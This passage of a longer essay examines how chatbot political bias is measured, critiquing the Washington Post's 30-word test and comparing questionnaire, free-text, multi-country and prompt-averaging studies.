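| Liberal | 0.42% | 3.54% |
| Conservative | 1.66% | 12.56% |

When the original models did take a position, their scores lay between those of the liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that earlier studies made off-the-shelf models look more ideological than they are by forcing them to choose.

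The avoidance rates support the criticism of forced choice, at least for these two older models. The evidence on their left-right position is much weaker. GPT-3.5 took a position on only about eight of the 105 statements in an average run, so its score depends on few answers. Falling between a model trained to be liberal and one trained to be conservative is also easy, since a model with a clear lean could do so too.

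The item estimates have a similar limitation. Each statement had 630 answers, but these came from only six versions of two models, and four of the versions had been trained to differ politically. The weights therefore show which statements best separate those six versions. With differently trained versions, the same method could produce different weights and a different centre. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that their tool measures bias relative to the baseline models, and they call their work a pilot study.

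## The Washington Post's 30-word test of June 2026

In June 2026 The Washington Post put 30 political questions to six chatbot models. It reported that GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* repeated the figure without mentioning that the Post had limited every answer to 30 words. A critic later reran the test on two of the models and removed the restrictions in stages, which makes it possible to estimate their effect on the result.

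### The method and the results

The Post sent its questions through the companies' APIs, with no personalisation. The questions generally offered two alternatives, such as abolishing or retaining the death penalty in the United States. Each question came with five instructions: write no more than 30 words, write at a ninth-grade reading level (age 14 or 15), avoid the first person, leave out details of the prompt, and do not "give the essay a title". The Post did not tell the model to pick a side or to present both.

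A reporter then read each answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of answers:

| Model | Only left | Only right | Both | Only left minus only right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 24 | 1 | 5 | 23 |
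| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21 | 2 | 7 | 19 |
| Arya (Gab) | 15 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 13 | 0 | 17 | 13 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 12 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 2 | 0 | 28 | 2 |

Mediaite called Grok and Gemini "by far the most balanced". The two are equal in the last column, but Gemini almost always gave both sides, while Grok usually gave only one, sometimes the left's and sometimes the right's.

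With 30 questions, each answer counts for 3.3 percentage points. Arya, Claude and Grok differ by at most three left-only answers, so their order could easily change with another set of questions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini are much too far apart for their order to change that easily. Treating the 30 questions as a random sample of political questions gives a 95% interval of about 63% to 90% for GPT-5.5's share. They are not a random sample, so this interval is only a rough guide.

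The Post checked that the models answered consistently. Its labels also seem reproducible. When the critic had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the same 180 answers, its labels matched the reporter's on 178. Careless labeling therefore can't explain the result, and most of the dispute concerns the prompt, the questions and the meaning of the categories.

### The study behind the questions

The questions came from research by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University. They had 24 models from eight companies answer 30 questions and showed the answers to Americans without naming the models. The raters compared answers head to head and judged whether each was slanted and in which direction. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, or 18 per person.

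Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that raters saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Raters' placements of Google's and DeepSeek's models did not differ significantly from neutral.

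The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used words such as "complex" and "sides" more often, and raters found them less slanted, better and more trustworthy. Hall adds in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted. This finding is weaker evidence, because people who like an answer may be less inclined to call it slanted. The neutral-stance experiment largely avoids this problem, because the researchers chose which answers would come from the neutral prompt.

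In both this study and the Post's test, OpenAI is at or near the left end and Google is closest to neutral. The other companies' results differ considerably between the two. Raters in 2025 saw DeepSeek as neutral, but the Post classed 70% of its answers as left-only. Grok was the most left-leaning model in a rerun that Hall dates to late summer 2025, yet it gave by far the most right-only answers in the Post's test. Part of the change may be real, because the companies had released new versions in the meantime, but the two studies also scored answers differently.

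### Rating an answer and coding it

The Post's coder decided whether an answer included an argument for each side. A rater gives an overall impression, which can also depend on tone, the order of the arguments and how much space each one gets. If an answer spends 25 words arguing for abolishing the death penalty and five for keeping it, the Post's coder would record "both", but many readers would call the answer slanted.

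A rating also depends on who reads the answer. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 controversial issues and grouped the raters by their own position on each issue. Some answers gave each side one short paragraph. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval of these balanced answers was 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the liberal side.

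However, balanced answers did not please everyone. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one arguing only the conservative case. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because they thought the issue did not have two sides. A coder following a rubric would record "both" for that answer regardless of what the reader thought of vouchers.

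Ratings are therefore better evidence of whether people will trust a chatbot, and coding is better evidence of what it left out. Hall also warns that models' grades for slant often differ from the American public's, so a tester can't rely on a judge model to predict the ratings.

### What a word limit removes

A word limit standardises answers so that raters and coders do not react to differences in length, and it makes large numbers of answers practical to read. It also forces the model to omit material, which can change how an answer is categorised.

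Thirty words are enough to mention both sides. This invented answer needs only 18:

> Supporters say the death penalty delivers justice and may deter murder. Opponents cite wrongful executions and its cost.

A 30-word answer, however, has hardly any room to explain or weigh the arguments. Suppose a model would normally give three arguments for abolition and two against. If it has space for only two and keeps those it treats as most important, both may favour abolition. A modest 60–40 difference in emphasis then becomes a left-only answer. If this happens on most questions, the model gets a very high left-only share even though its longer answers regularly include the other side.

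In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) studied this kind of selection. They asked eight models questions on 28 debate topics, with limits of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words and with no limit. They adapted their instructions partly from the Dartmouth and Stanford study. A judge model then checked each answer for the arguments it asserted from a professional debater's list of 243, which had nearly equal numbers for and against.

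Every model covered fewer arguments at shorter word limits. The researchers gave each argument from 0 to 3 points according to how consistently a model asserted it across the limits from 50 to 200 words. They then averaged the points over all the arguments on the economic axis, counting left-wing arguments as positive and right-wing ones as negative. On the social axis, they counted libertarian arguments as positive and authoritarian ones as negative. The results, which they call tilts, averaged 0.18 on the economic axis and 0.30 on the social one. A model that treated all the arguments alike would have scored 0.06 and 0.04, because the list is not perfectly balanced.

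All eight models still gave more space to left-wing and libertarian arguments when the limit was 150 words or more, or when there was no limit. The economic result comes from only nine topics, and the study doesn't reproduce the Post's conditions because its shortest limit was 50 words. Its results do suggest that a word limit mostly exposes and exaggerates an existing difference in emphasis, and that a model without such a difference would be unlikely to drop one side more often than the other.

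### Removing the restrictions

The critic's main objection was that almost nobody asks a chatbot for a 30-word answer at a ninth-grade reading level. To test whether this mattered, the critic reran the questions with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The percentages imply about five answers per question in each version. The shares of left-only answers were:

| Version | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
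| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun with the Post's instructions | Similar | 38.0% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the five instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The criticism of the word limit holds for both models, but the limit was not the only cause. Removing it lowered GPT-5.5's share by about 18 points, and removing the other four instructions lowered it by another 28. For Claude, the word limit made a larger difference than the other four instructions. These figures depend on the order in which the instructions were removed, because an instruction may affect a long answer differently than a short one.

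It is less obvious why the other instructions mattered. When the critic tested them separately, the ban on a title seemed to have more effect than the reading level, possibly because that instruction calls the answer an "essay", and essays often argue for one side. The differences were within the margin of error, so this is only a plausible guess. If it is right, a word meant only to control the format encouraged the chatbots to give a verdict.

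Questions worded like "abolish or retain?" also sound like requests to choose, but the wording can't be the main cause of the 80%, because the share fell to 34% when the critic kept the questions and removed only the instructions.

Longer answers were harder to classify. The critic's two judge models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, disagreed most about answers written without the word limit. Fable sometimes recorded "both" when a text mentioned a right-leaning idea but gave it little weight. Each judge was also made by the developer of one of the tested models, although a third judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on about 90% of the disputed labels it reviewed. The Post's limit made the labels more reliable but the answers less typical.

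### Questions on which few people take the other side

The critic also objected to the questions. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The Post counted support for conquest as the right-leaning position, but the critic doubts that most Republicans would agree. The Decoder reports that Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour, saying that expansion could strengthen the US economy. Under the Post's scheme, Gemini therefore counted as more balanced than a model that simply opposed conquest.

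For the last row of the table, the critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. Judging from the published numbers, this removed 11 of the 30 questions. About 65% of GPT-5.5's answers to those 11 were left-only, compared with 16% for the other 19. For Claude, the shares were about 25% and 0%.

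So a considerable part of the remaining lean came from questions with an unpopular right-leaning option. The 30% threshold is a choice, and a lower one would have kept more of these questions. A researcher studying how chatbots treat minority opinions might keep all 30 questions, but the smaller set is better suited to a claim about bias against ordinary conservatives.

Some of the wording also favoured one side. One question asked whether the government should decide which classes colleges teach or whether "academic freedom" should prevail. Few conservatives would say they oppose academic freedom, so an answer that praises it may not be left-wing.

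The critic also objects that the evidence sometimes supports the position the Post classed as left-leaning, and gives tariffs as an example. The Decoder similarly notes that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. This may excuse some one-sided answers, but not all. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans support. People can agree on the basic facts about the death penalty and still disagree about which values matter most, as Hall told Harrison, so evidence can't settle that question.

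### What "only left-leaning arguments" means

A left-only answer omits the other side's arguments, but that doesn't show how strongly the answer favours its conclusion or whether the model could have explained the opposing case. Under the Post's three categories, a cautious argument for a slightly higher minimum wage and a demand to nationalise the banks are both left-only if neither text mentions the other side.

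The "both" category has the opposite weakness. If a model presented both sides every time and then always recommended the left-wing policy, it would get a perfect score for balance. To look for this, the critic had judge models score the answers to the 19 remaining questions again, with stricter criteria and with none of the Post's instructions in the prompt:

| Share of answers | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
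|---|---|---|
| Only left-leaning arguments, in the Post's categories | 15.8% | 0% |
| At least some preference for the left | 72.6% | 29.5% |
| Overall position left of centre | 67.4% | 15.8% |

By the Post's categories, GPT-5.5 now looked largely balanced. By the stricter criteria, it still leaned left in about two thirds of its answers or more, although only 10.5% were solidly left-wing. The Post's categories therefore exaggerated the lean when answers were short and hid much of it when they were long. The fall from 80% to 15.8% does not show that the lean had almost vanished.

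The stricter scores also call for some caution because they come from judge models, and weighing an answer's framing and evidence involves more discretion than checking whether it contains an argument. The critic checked a sample by hand and compared the judges with each other, but only for two chatbots, so there are no equivalent figures for Grok, DeepSeek, Arya or Gemini.

### The case for the test

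All six models faced the same word limit, and Gemini still gave both sides in 28 of 30 answers, so the limit didn't make balance impossible. A developer can train a model to mention both sides even in short answers, and Google appears to have done so. A spokeswoman told the Post that the company designs Gemini to give balanced responses that favour no political ideology.

GPT-5.5 had a higher left-only share than Claude in every version of the rerun, so the word limit did not reverse their order there either. But the gap shrank from about 45 points without the word limit to 25 without any of the instructions, and to 16 after the critic also removed the 11 questions. The Post's test is therefore better evidence that GPT-5.5 was the more one-sided model than it is for any particular number for either model.

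Short answers are also worth testing because some people ask for a quick reply and others may read only the first lines of a long one. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found that the first argument in an answer was libertarian 62.5% of the time on social topics and left-wing 57.3% of the time on economic ones. A reader who stops early would see more of one side than a reader who finishes, though the difference is far smaller than one might expect from the Post's 80%.

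According to Business Today, Westwood drew a broader conclusion from the Post's results, saying that the tools were not, on average, "presenting a truly neutral representation of really nuanced policy debates". The results support his point about neutrality better than his point about nuance. Gemini's answers show that the models could have been more neutral in 30 words, but no model could have represented a nuanced debate at that length.

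### From 30 words to ordinary use

Anthropic told the Post that it trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints equally and tests for bias before every launch. It also objected that the test was unlike ordinary use. The rerun supports that objection, since Claude's left-only share fell from 38.0% to 9.3% without the instructions. OpenAI, SpaceX (the owner of xAI), DeepSeek and Gab had not replied by the day of publication.

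The lack of personalisation was probably a smaller problem than the word limit. In its November 2026 study of real ChatGPT accounts, the Algorithms+Elections Project found that switching memory on increased the difference in slant between two answers by only about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. But those answers concerned candidates, voting and the administration, so the effect on policy questions like the Post's could differ.

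Stray and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by taking their questions from real Reddit posts and collecting the models' default answers with minimal prompting. GPT 5.4's answers had an average approval of 0.72 among people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among those on the conservative side. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.69 and 0.62, Claude Opus 4.6 0.70 and 0.64, and Grok 4.1 0.61 and 0.60. GPT again had the largest gap in favour of liberals, but Gemini was no longer an outlier. Stray and colleagues tested different versions from the Post and measured approval rather than the presence of an argument, but their results suggest that the Post's contrast between 80% and 7% probably overstates how different the two companies' products seem to their users.

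OpenAI applied its bias test to a sample of real ChatGPT conversations in 2025 and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias. That figure isn't comparable with the Post's 80%, because it includes responses to requests for recipes, code and everything else people ask. If one response in 100 were about politics, a rate of 0.01% of all responses could mean that 1% of the political ones were biased. OpenAI's estimate also covers older models and uses the company's own definition of bias. A comparison with the Post's result would require the rate for political conversations alone and the same rules for deciding what counts as one-sided.

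## Whether different instruments give the same classification

Every kind of test discussed so far has weaknesses, yet most studies place most chatbots left of centre. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) acknowledges shortcomings in the methods but argues that the large number of papers reporting a left-wing lean is convincing evidence that it exists.

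Agreement between tests is good evidence for a classification if the tests have unrelated flaws. Ten inaccurate thermometers can't establish the exact temperature, but if their errors are unrelated and all ten read below zero, it is probably freezing. If all ten are in the same freezer, their agreement is no evidence about the weather outside.

A classification can describe a chatbot's direction (which side of the centre it falls on), its distance from the centre, and its ranking (whether it is further left or right than other chatbots). Two tests can agree on direction but disagree on distance and ranking.

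### Questionnaires that agree

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chat models, ten times each. He ran the tests in December 2023 and January 2024 on models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the questionnaires placed the models left of centre. On the Political Compass Test, they averaged -3.7 on the economic axis and -4.2 on the social one. The clearest exception was the Nolan Test, which classified most of the models as centrist.

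Rozado asked the models to choose one of the permitted answers. When he left out that request, lowered the temperature and allowed longer replies, the average share of unusable replies rose from 11% to 20%, but the scores hardly changed. The request to choose probably didn't create the lean by itself, but both versions of the prompt included the answer options.

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 newer models with three questionnaires: the PCT, 8Values (70 items) and SapplyValues (46 items). The models had to reply with the code of one answer option. 8Values and SapplyValues include a neutral option, but the prompt discouraged its use. The reference point was each questionnaire's own centre. The published averages give these counts:

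| Questionnaire | Models on the economic left | Models on the libertarian side |
|---|---|---|
| PCT | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 |
| 8Values | 25 of 26 | 23 of 26 |
| SapplyValues | 25 of 26 | 5 of 26 |

On the PCT, 25 of the 26 models were in the left-libertarian quadrant. The exception, Cohere's Command R, was economically left and slightly authoritarian. The three questionnaires gave almost entirely the same results for economic direction, but their results for authority differed. On SapplyValues, 21 models scored on the authoritarian side, though mostly by less than two points.

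Sakhawat and colleagues plausibly suggest that a language model's "libertarian" PCT result may mostly reflect progressive views on culture. Models with more libertarian PCT scores also tended to score as more progressive on the cultural axis of SapplyValues (a correlation of 0.64, ignoring the sign), but their PCT scores were almost unrelated to their scores on its authority axis (0.05).

### Errors that questionnaires share

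Agreement between questionnaires is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Suppose a model's score on questionnaire j is

Xⱼ = T + B + eⱼ

Suppose a model's score on questionnaire j is T + B + eⱼ, where T is the model's true position, B is an error that all the questionnaires share, and eⱼ is an error specific to questionnaire j. Averaging many questionnaires reduces the specific errors but leaves B unchanged. If the specific errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the average over 11 questionnaires has a standard deviation of 1/√11 ≈ 0.3. A model with a true position of 0 and a shared error of -2 would then average about -2, and about 98% of such questionnaires would place it on the left, which would make the wrong classification look very well established.

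Törnberg and Schimmel found evidence of an error that different instruments can share. Under the usual prompt, all six of their models leaned left on the Political Compass Test (PCT), Pew's typology quiz and a set of 1,540 Pew survey questions, but a conservative introduction moved the answers sharply to the right. If assumptions about an anonymous user produced part of the original lean, they would have affected the results on all three instruments, and would also affect those on a fourth questionnaire given with the same prompt.

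Questionnaires can agree because they contain similar items, even if the model has no consistent ideology. For example, a model that strongly favours environmental regulation but is moderate on everything else will look somewhat left-wing on every questionnaire that asks about the environment.

### Adding free text

Rozado tried to overcome the limits of questionnaires in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a report published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. It combines four methods:

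- Rozado collected 1,000 two-word phrases typical of each party in Congress, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans, and measured which party's vocabulary the models' texts resembled more.
- GPT-4o mini labelled the models' policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
- GPT-4o mini also labelled the tone of the models' texts about 290 public figures.
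- The models took three questionnaires, including the PCT.

Chat models generally leaned left on all four methods. The first three use free text, so the lack of a neutral answer option can't explain their results. Rozado also included two models he had trained, one to be left-wing and one to be right-wing, and they mostly scored on the expected sides. These results are better evidence than the 11 questionnaires provided.

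The four methods are not fully independent, however. The first two analysed the same policy recommendations, and the second and third used the same judge model. Rozado also points out that phrases typical of Democrats may be more common in everyday language. A politically neutral text could then resemble Democratic speeches more than Republican ones.

To rank the models, Rozado converted each result to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it was from the models' average, and averaged each model's four z-scores. A z-score of 0 means that a model is average for the group, even if the whole group leans left, so only the four separate results can show such a lean.

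The models' ranking also depends on how the methods are weighted. Suppose higher z-scores mean a stronger left-wing lean. Model A scores 0.5 on each of the three free-text methods and -1.2 on the questionnaires, which together count as one method, while model B scores 0 on everything. With the four methods weighted equally, A averages (1.5 − 1.2)/4 ≈ 0.08 and ranks to the left of B. If the three questionnaires counted as separate methods and A scored -1.2 on each, A would average (1.5 − 3.6)/6 = -0.35 and rank to the right of B. Rozado acknowledges that a different mixture of methods might produce a different ranking.

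### Voting on Swiss referendums

Barmettler compared a voting task with a questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application. The analysis used 67 of the questionnaire's 75 questions. Sixty-six models chose between "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" and "no", and Barmettler compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. Most models agreed most with the left-wing parties and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

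For the second task, nine models read official summaries of 48 national referendums and voted yes or no. Their votes were compared with the parties' voting recommendations. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main version. Of the remaining eight models, five now agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. On average, the models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte on Smartvote, but 22 points less on the referendums.

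Barmettler's preferred explanation is that the models like progressive principles but become cautious when they face a concrete proposal with costs. Left-wing parties more often recommend change, so a habit of voting No would reduce agreement with them most. An invented example shows what follows. If a model votes No 90% of the time regardless of content, it will agree with a party that recommends Yes on 70% of the votes in

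0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 34%

of cases, and with a party that recommends Yes on 40% in 58% of cases. The model looks closer to the second party without having any preference about the proposals.

This fits Grok and Mistral, which voted No on most proposals of either kind, but not the other six models, which voted Yes on 45–65% of the referendums when asked in German. The contrast between abstract and concrete questions is also less clear than it sounds, because Smartvote asks about specific policies too, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month.

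Another possible cause is that the models memorized the results. The votes took place between 2021 and 2026, and GPT-5.4 matched the actual result in 47 of 48 cases. A model that repeated the results would agree most with the parties most often on the winning side, which may well be the centrist ones, although Barmettler argues that memorizing results would not determine which party a model agrees with. For two models, at least eight of the votes took place after their release. These models matched the results slightly less often on those votes, but the sample is too small to settle the question.

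*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* provides some evidence that real proposals don't always make models centrist. The models in that study, mostly small or older ones, came out roughly centre-left when they voted on Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliamentary motions. In Norway they were close to the main progressive parties, while in Spain they were between the moderate left and the centre. In the Netherlands they were economically centre-left but much less progressive on cultural issues than the Dutch left.

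### Danish and Swedish parties

University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* describes two experiments from February and March 2026 with models from several companies, including OpenAI and Google. In one, the models took positions on statements from Danish candidate tests, which voters use to compare their views with those of politicians. All the models scored at the centre or left of it, close to parties such as the Social Democrats.

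In the other experiment, the models recommended parties to fictitious voters whose views came from real candidates' answers. They recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never named the Conservatives as a first choice. So the models did not simply recommend the parties closest to their own measured positions.

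The Swedish study by Bruinsma and colleagues gave the models writing tasks instead of asking them for their positions. Using only the prompts meant to be neutral, the researchers compared each model's average stance on 97 of the issues with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, on a scale from -2 (against the proposition) to +2 (for it). The Social Democrats were numerically closest to all six models, at average distances between 1.45 and 1.52 points. But the differences between parties were small, and none remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. In its summary of the result, Chalmers University of Technology said the models usually ended up in the middle of Swedish politics.

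The distance measure favours that conclusion. Each party's answers are scored -2, -1, +1 or +2, never 0. If a model writes neutral texts about everything, its distance from a party is the average strength of the party's answers, whether they are left-wing or right-wing. The "closest" party is then the one that most often answered "agree" or "disagree" rather than "completely agree" or "completely disagree". This matters most for GPT, which wrote the most neutral texts. Its distances from the Social Democrats and the Centre Party differ by less than 0.001 points.

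The prompts may also have encouraged agreement. One prompt meant to be neutral asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites arguments in favour. No model given the neutral prompts wrote mostly opposing texts on any issue. The researchers had also not finished checking the judge model's labels against those of human coders.

Grok differed from the other models in ways that these problems don't easily explain. It supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act more strongly than the others (1.92 vs. 0.79) but opposed a third legal gender, which the others supported (-0.46 vs. 0.83). A habit of agreeing would have raised both scores. Grok was also more supportive of requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants. Overall, it was equally close to the Social Democrats and the conservative Moderates.

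### Why the results can differ without a mistake

The four 2026 studies asked different things of the models and compared the answers with different reference points:

| Instrument | Answer format | Reference point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCT | Four degrees of agreement | The test's own zero | 25 of 26 models left-libertarian |
| Smartvote | Four options from yes to no | 184 Swiss members of parliament | Left of the parliamentary average |
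| Swiss referendums | Yes or no | Party recommendations | Most models closest to the centre |
| Danish candidate tests | Positions on statements | Danish parties | Centre or left of centre |
| Swedish writing tasks | Free text, sorted afterwards | Eight parties' positions | Near the middle, with Grok apart |

The classifications differ partly because the instruments measure different things. A person may support higher wages in principle and still vote against a particular minimum-wage law. Both positions are sincere, but a questionnaire about principles would count only the first. A writing task measures which arguments a model supplies, which may not match its stated opinion or its vote.

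The instruments also define the centre differently. The PCT has its own zero, whereas the Swedish study compares models with the parties currently in parliament. According to Bruinsma and colleagues, similar writing tasks about American politics placed every tested model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that the same kind of text looks more moderate in Sweden because Swedish politics is generally further left. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different issues and models.

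The same answers can be closest to different parties depending on how closeness is measured. On Smartvote, the models had the highest average agreement with the Social Democrats and the Greens. When Barmettler drew a two-dimensional map from the politicians' answers, the centre of the group of models was closest to the Green Liberals and Die Mitte. The agreement score used all 67 questions, while the map captured only about two thirds of the variation between politicians. Both calculations are valid, but the agreement score supports the label "left-wing" and the map supports "centre-left".

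A model's performance on one task may not predict how it does on another. Sakhawat and colleagues had 26 models rate the political slant of 1,063 news articles. The models' questionnaire scores did not significantly predict their errors, but with only 26 models, the researchers could easily have missed a modest relationship.

### What independent agreement would look like

Agreement between two instruments is strong evidence when they are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. This requires different answer formats, items from different authors, and different judges. Ideally, their known errors also push scores in opposite directions. For example, a model that tends to agree with everything might score as left-wing both on a test where agreement counts as left-wing and on one where it counts as right-wing. Its habit of agreeing could not explain both results.

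Psychologists compare instruments using a multitrait–multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between several traits, each measured in several ways. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits by the same method. Sakhawat and colleagues made such a table, but their three questionnaires are all multiple-choice, which makes them almost a single method, so the table is a weak test of whether format affects the results.

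Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan come closer to providing independent evidence, because they analysed open-ended answers on debate topics. They measured emphasis in three ways: coverage, priority and elaboration. All eight models fell in the left-libertarian quadrant on every measure, as in most PCT studies. But the three measures used the same answers, so they count as one additional method, not three.

### Direction, distance and ranking

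Instruments agree most on whether a model leans left or right. Questionnaires, policy recommendations and debate arguments usually place chat models on the left, particularly on economic issues, and the free-text results make it unlikely that forced choice is the only cause. However, *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024) used survey-style questions on polarised issues and placed 12 of 41 models slightly right of centre. A review by Röttger and colleagues lists a 2023 paper by Thapa and colleagues that translated the PCT into Bangla and placed a version of GPT-3.5 on the authoritarian right, at about (2, 3). Rozado's English-language test placed GPT-3.5 at about (-5, -6), although the two versions of the model may have differed.

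The direction is also less certain outside the United States. The Swiss referendum results favour the centre, and the Swedish results don't show a significant preference for any party. "Left of the American centre" is therefore a safer description than "left-wing".

How far models score from the center depends on the instrument. The models Rozado tested averaged -3.7 on the economic axis of the PCT, which runs from -10 to +10. On the left-right axis of the Political Coordinates Test, which runs from -100 to +100, they averaged -11.4, or only about -1.1 on the PCT's scale.

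The choice of questions within a single survey can also change the measured lean. In Törnberg and Schimmel's study, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 57–63% of all 1,540 questions. On the 293 questions with the largest partisan gaps, the share rose to 75–82%. A researcher who chooses the most divisive questions will therefore report a stronger lean for the same models.

Models' rankings are fairly stable within one questionnaire. When Sakhawat and colleagues gave seven models ten versions of the opening question, differences between models explained at least 90% of the variation in scores on the axes they report, and the wording explained less than 2%. These shares depend on the choice of models, because wording explains a smaller share when the models differ more.

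Rankings agree only moderately between questionnaires. Sakhawat and colleagues report correlations of 0.92 and 0.91 between the PCT's economic axis and those of the other two questionnaires. But the published significance levels fit a sample of 70, which suggests that these correlations come from the seven models with ten prompts each. The average scores of all 26 models correlate at only about 0.71 for the PCT and 8Values and 0.53 for the PCT and SapplyValues. In Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's study, the rank correlations between the three measures of emphasis ranged from 0.48 to 0.81, even though all three used the same texts.

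Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking varied between instruments. Of 26 models, it was the most economically left-wing on the Political Compass Test, the fourth most on SapplyValues and the eighteenth most on 8Values. In the Swedish study, its profile was similar to those of Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral, and it was predominantly neutral on more issues than any model except GPT.

Changing the task may further weaken the agreement between rankings. Among the eight models Barmettler tested, the rank correlation between positions on Smartvote and on the referendums was -0.25. With so few models, the 95% interval is roughly -0.8 to +0.6, so the result is compatible with no relationship or a moderate one in either direction.

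Grok's economic position is the most consistent ranking result. Grok 4 had the least left-wing economic score on all three questionnaires that Sakhawat and colleagues used. On just one of Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's three measures, it was also the only one of eight models whose chosen economic arguments did not lean further left than the full list.

The results are not consistent on social issues. Grok 4 had the third most libertarian social score of the 26 models on the PCT, but in the Swedish texts Grok 4.3 supported a ban on burqas in public and life sentences for teenagers more strongly than the other models. The newer version may have different defaults, or the PCT may not measure the views that these Swedish issues bring out.

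## Designs that depend less on one prompt, format or scale

Researchers can make a result depend less on a single prompt, answer format or questionnaire by averaging over many prompts, comparing how a model treats requests from opposing sides, or building the scale from texts the model has written.

### Averaging over many prompts

In their study of the Political Compass Test (PCT), Debevc and colleagues varied eight features of the prompt at once:

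| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Language | 14 |
| Introduction before the proposition, including none | 6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 5 |
| Question first or options first | 2 |
| Type of answer label, such as capital letters or numbers | 4 |
| Arrangement of options and labels | 4 |
| Length of the political role description | 2 |
| Wording of the role description | 5 |

The last two features apply only when the prompt assigns the model a political role. There are 134,400 possible combinations with a role and 13,440 without one. Each combination has to be tested on all 62 propositions, so the researchers drew a sample of 300. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the versions of each feature evenly over the sample. Each language appeared in about 21 of the 300 prompts, and each arrangement of the options in about 75. A simple random draw could have produced 12 prompts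 in Slovenian and 30 in French, which would have moved the average towards the French results.

The researchers drew such a sample for six conditions (no role, a centrist role and a role for each quadrant) at three levels of numerical precision, for a total of 5,400 prompts per model. The four arrangements cancel out a model's preference for an answer's position or letter.

The sample also shows how much each feature matters. The first section split the variance of a coordinate C into the model's uncertainty under a fixed prompt s and the differences between prompts. Debevc and colleagues divide the second part further:

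Var(C) ≈ E[Var(C | s)] + V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₖ + R

Each V is the variance due to one feature, such as language, and R is the variation between prompts that no single feature explains. The sum is approximate because the features in the sample are not perfectly independent.

Suppose differences in language contribute a standard deviation of 0.6 points to the scores, differences in the instruction 0.4, and all other differences between prompts 0.5. The variances add, so the standard deviation between prompts is √(0.36 + 0.16 + 0.25) ≈ 0.88. Testing in only one language would reduce it to 0.64, so much of the dependence on the prompt would remain.

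In the real data, language was one of the largest influences, often shifting the coordinates by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian shifted them about as much as French and German did, so a shortage of training text in some languages doesn't obviously explain the effect. The political roles usually kept their relative positions in every language. Debevc and colleagues therefore think the shifts more likely come from translation than from the models having different politics in each language.

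The averages still vary with political content. Gemma 3 12B had an economic coordinate of -2.73 with no assigned role, -7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire. A model that chose answers by their position in the list would have scored near zero in all three conditions.

Averaging across prompts can't remove errors that all the prompts share. Here, those errors could come from the 62 propositions, the four answer options or the scoring rule.

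### Why a temperature of zero hides uncertainty

Testers often set the temperature to zero so that a prompt always produces the same answer. Suppose a proposition scores +1 for agreement and -1 for disagreement. At a temperature of 1, a model agrees 55% of the time under one wording of the instruction and 45% under another. At zero, it always gives the more likely answer:

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
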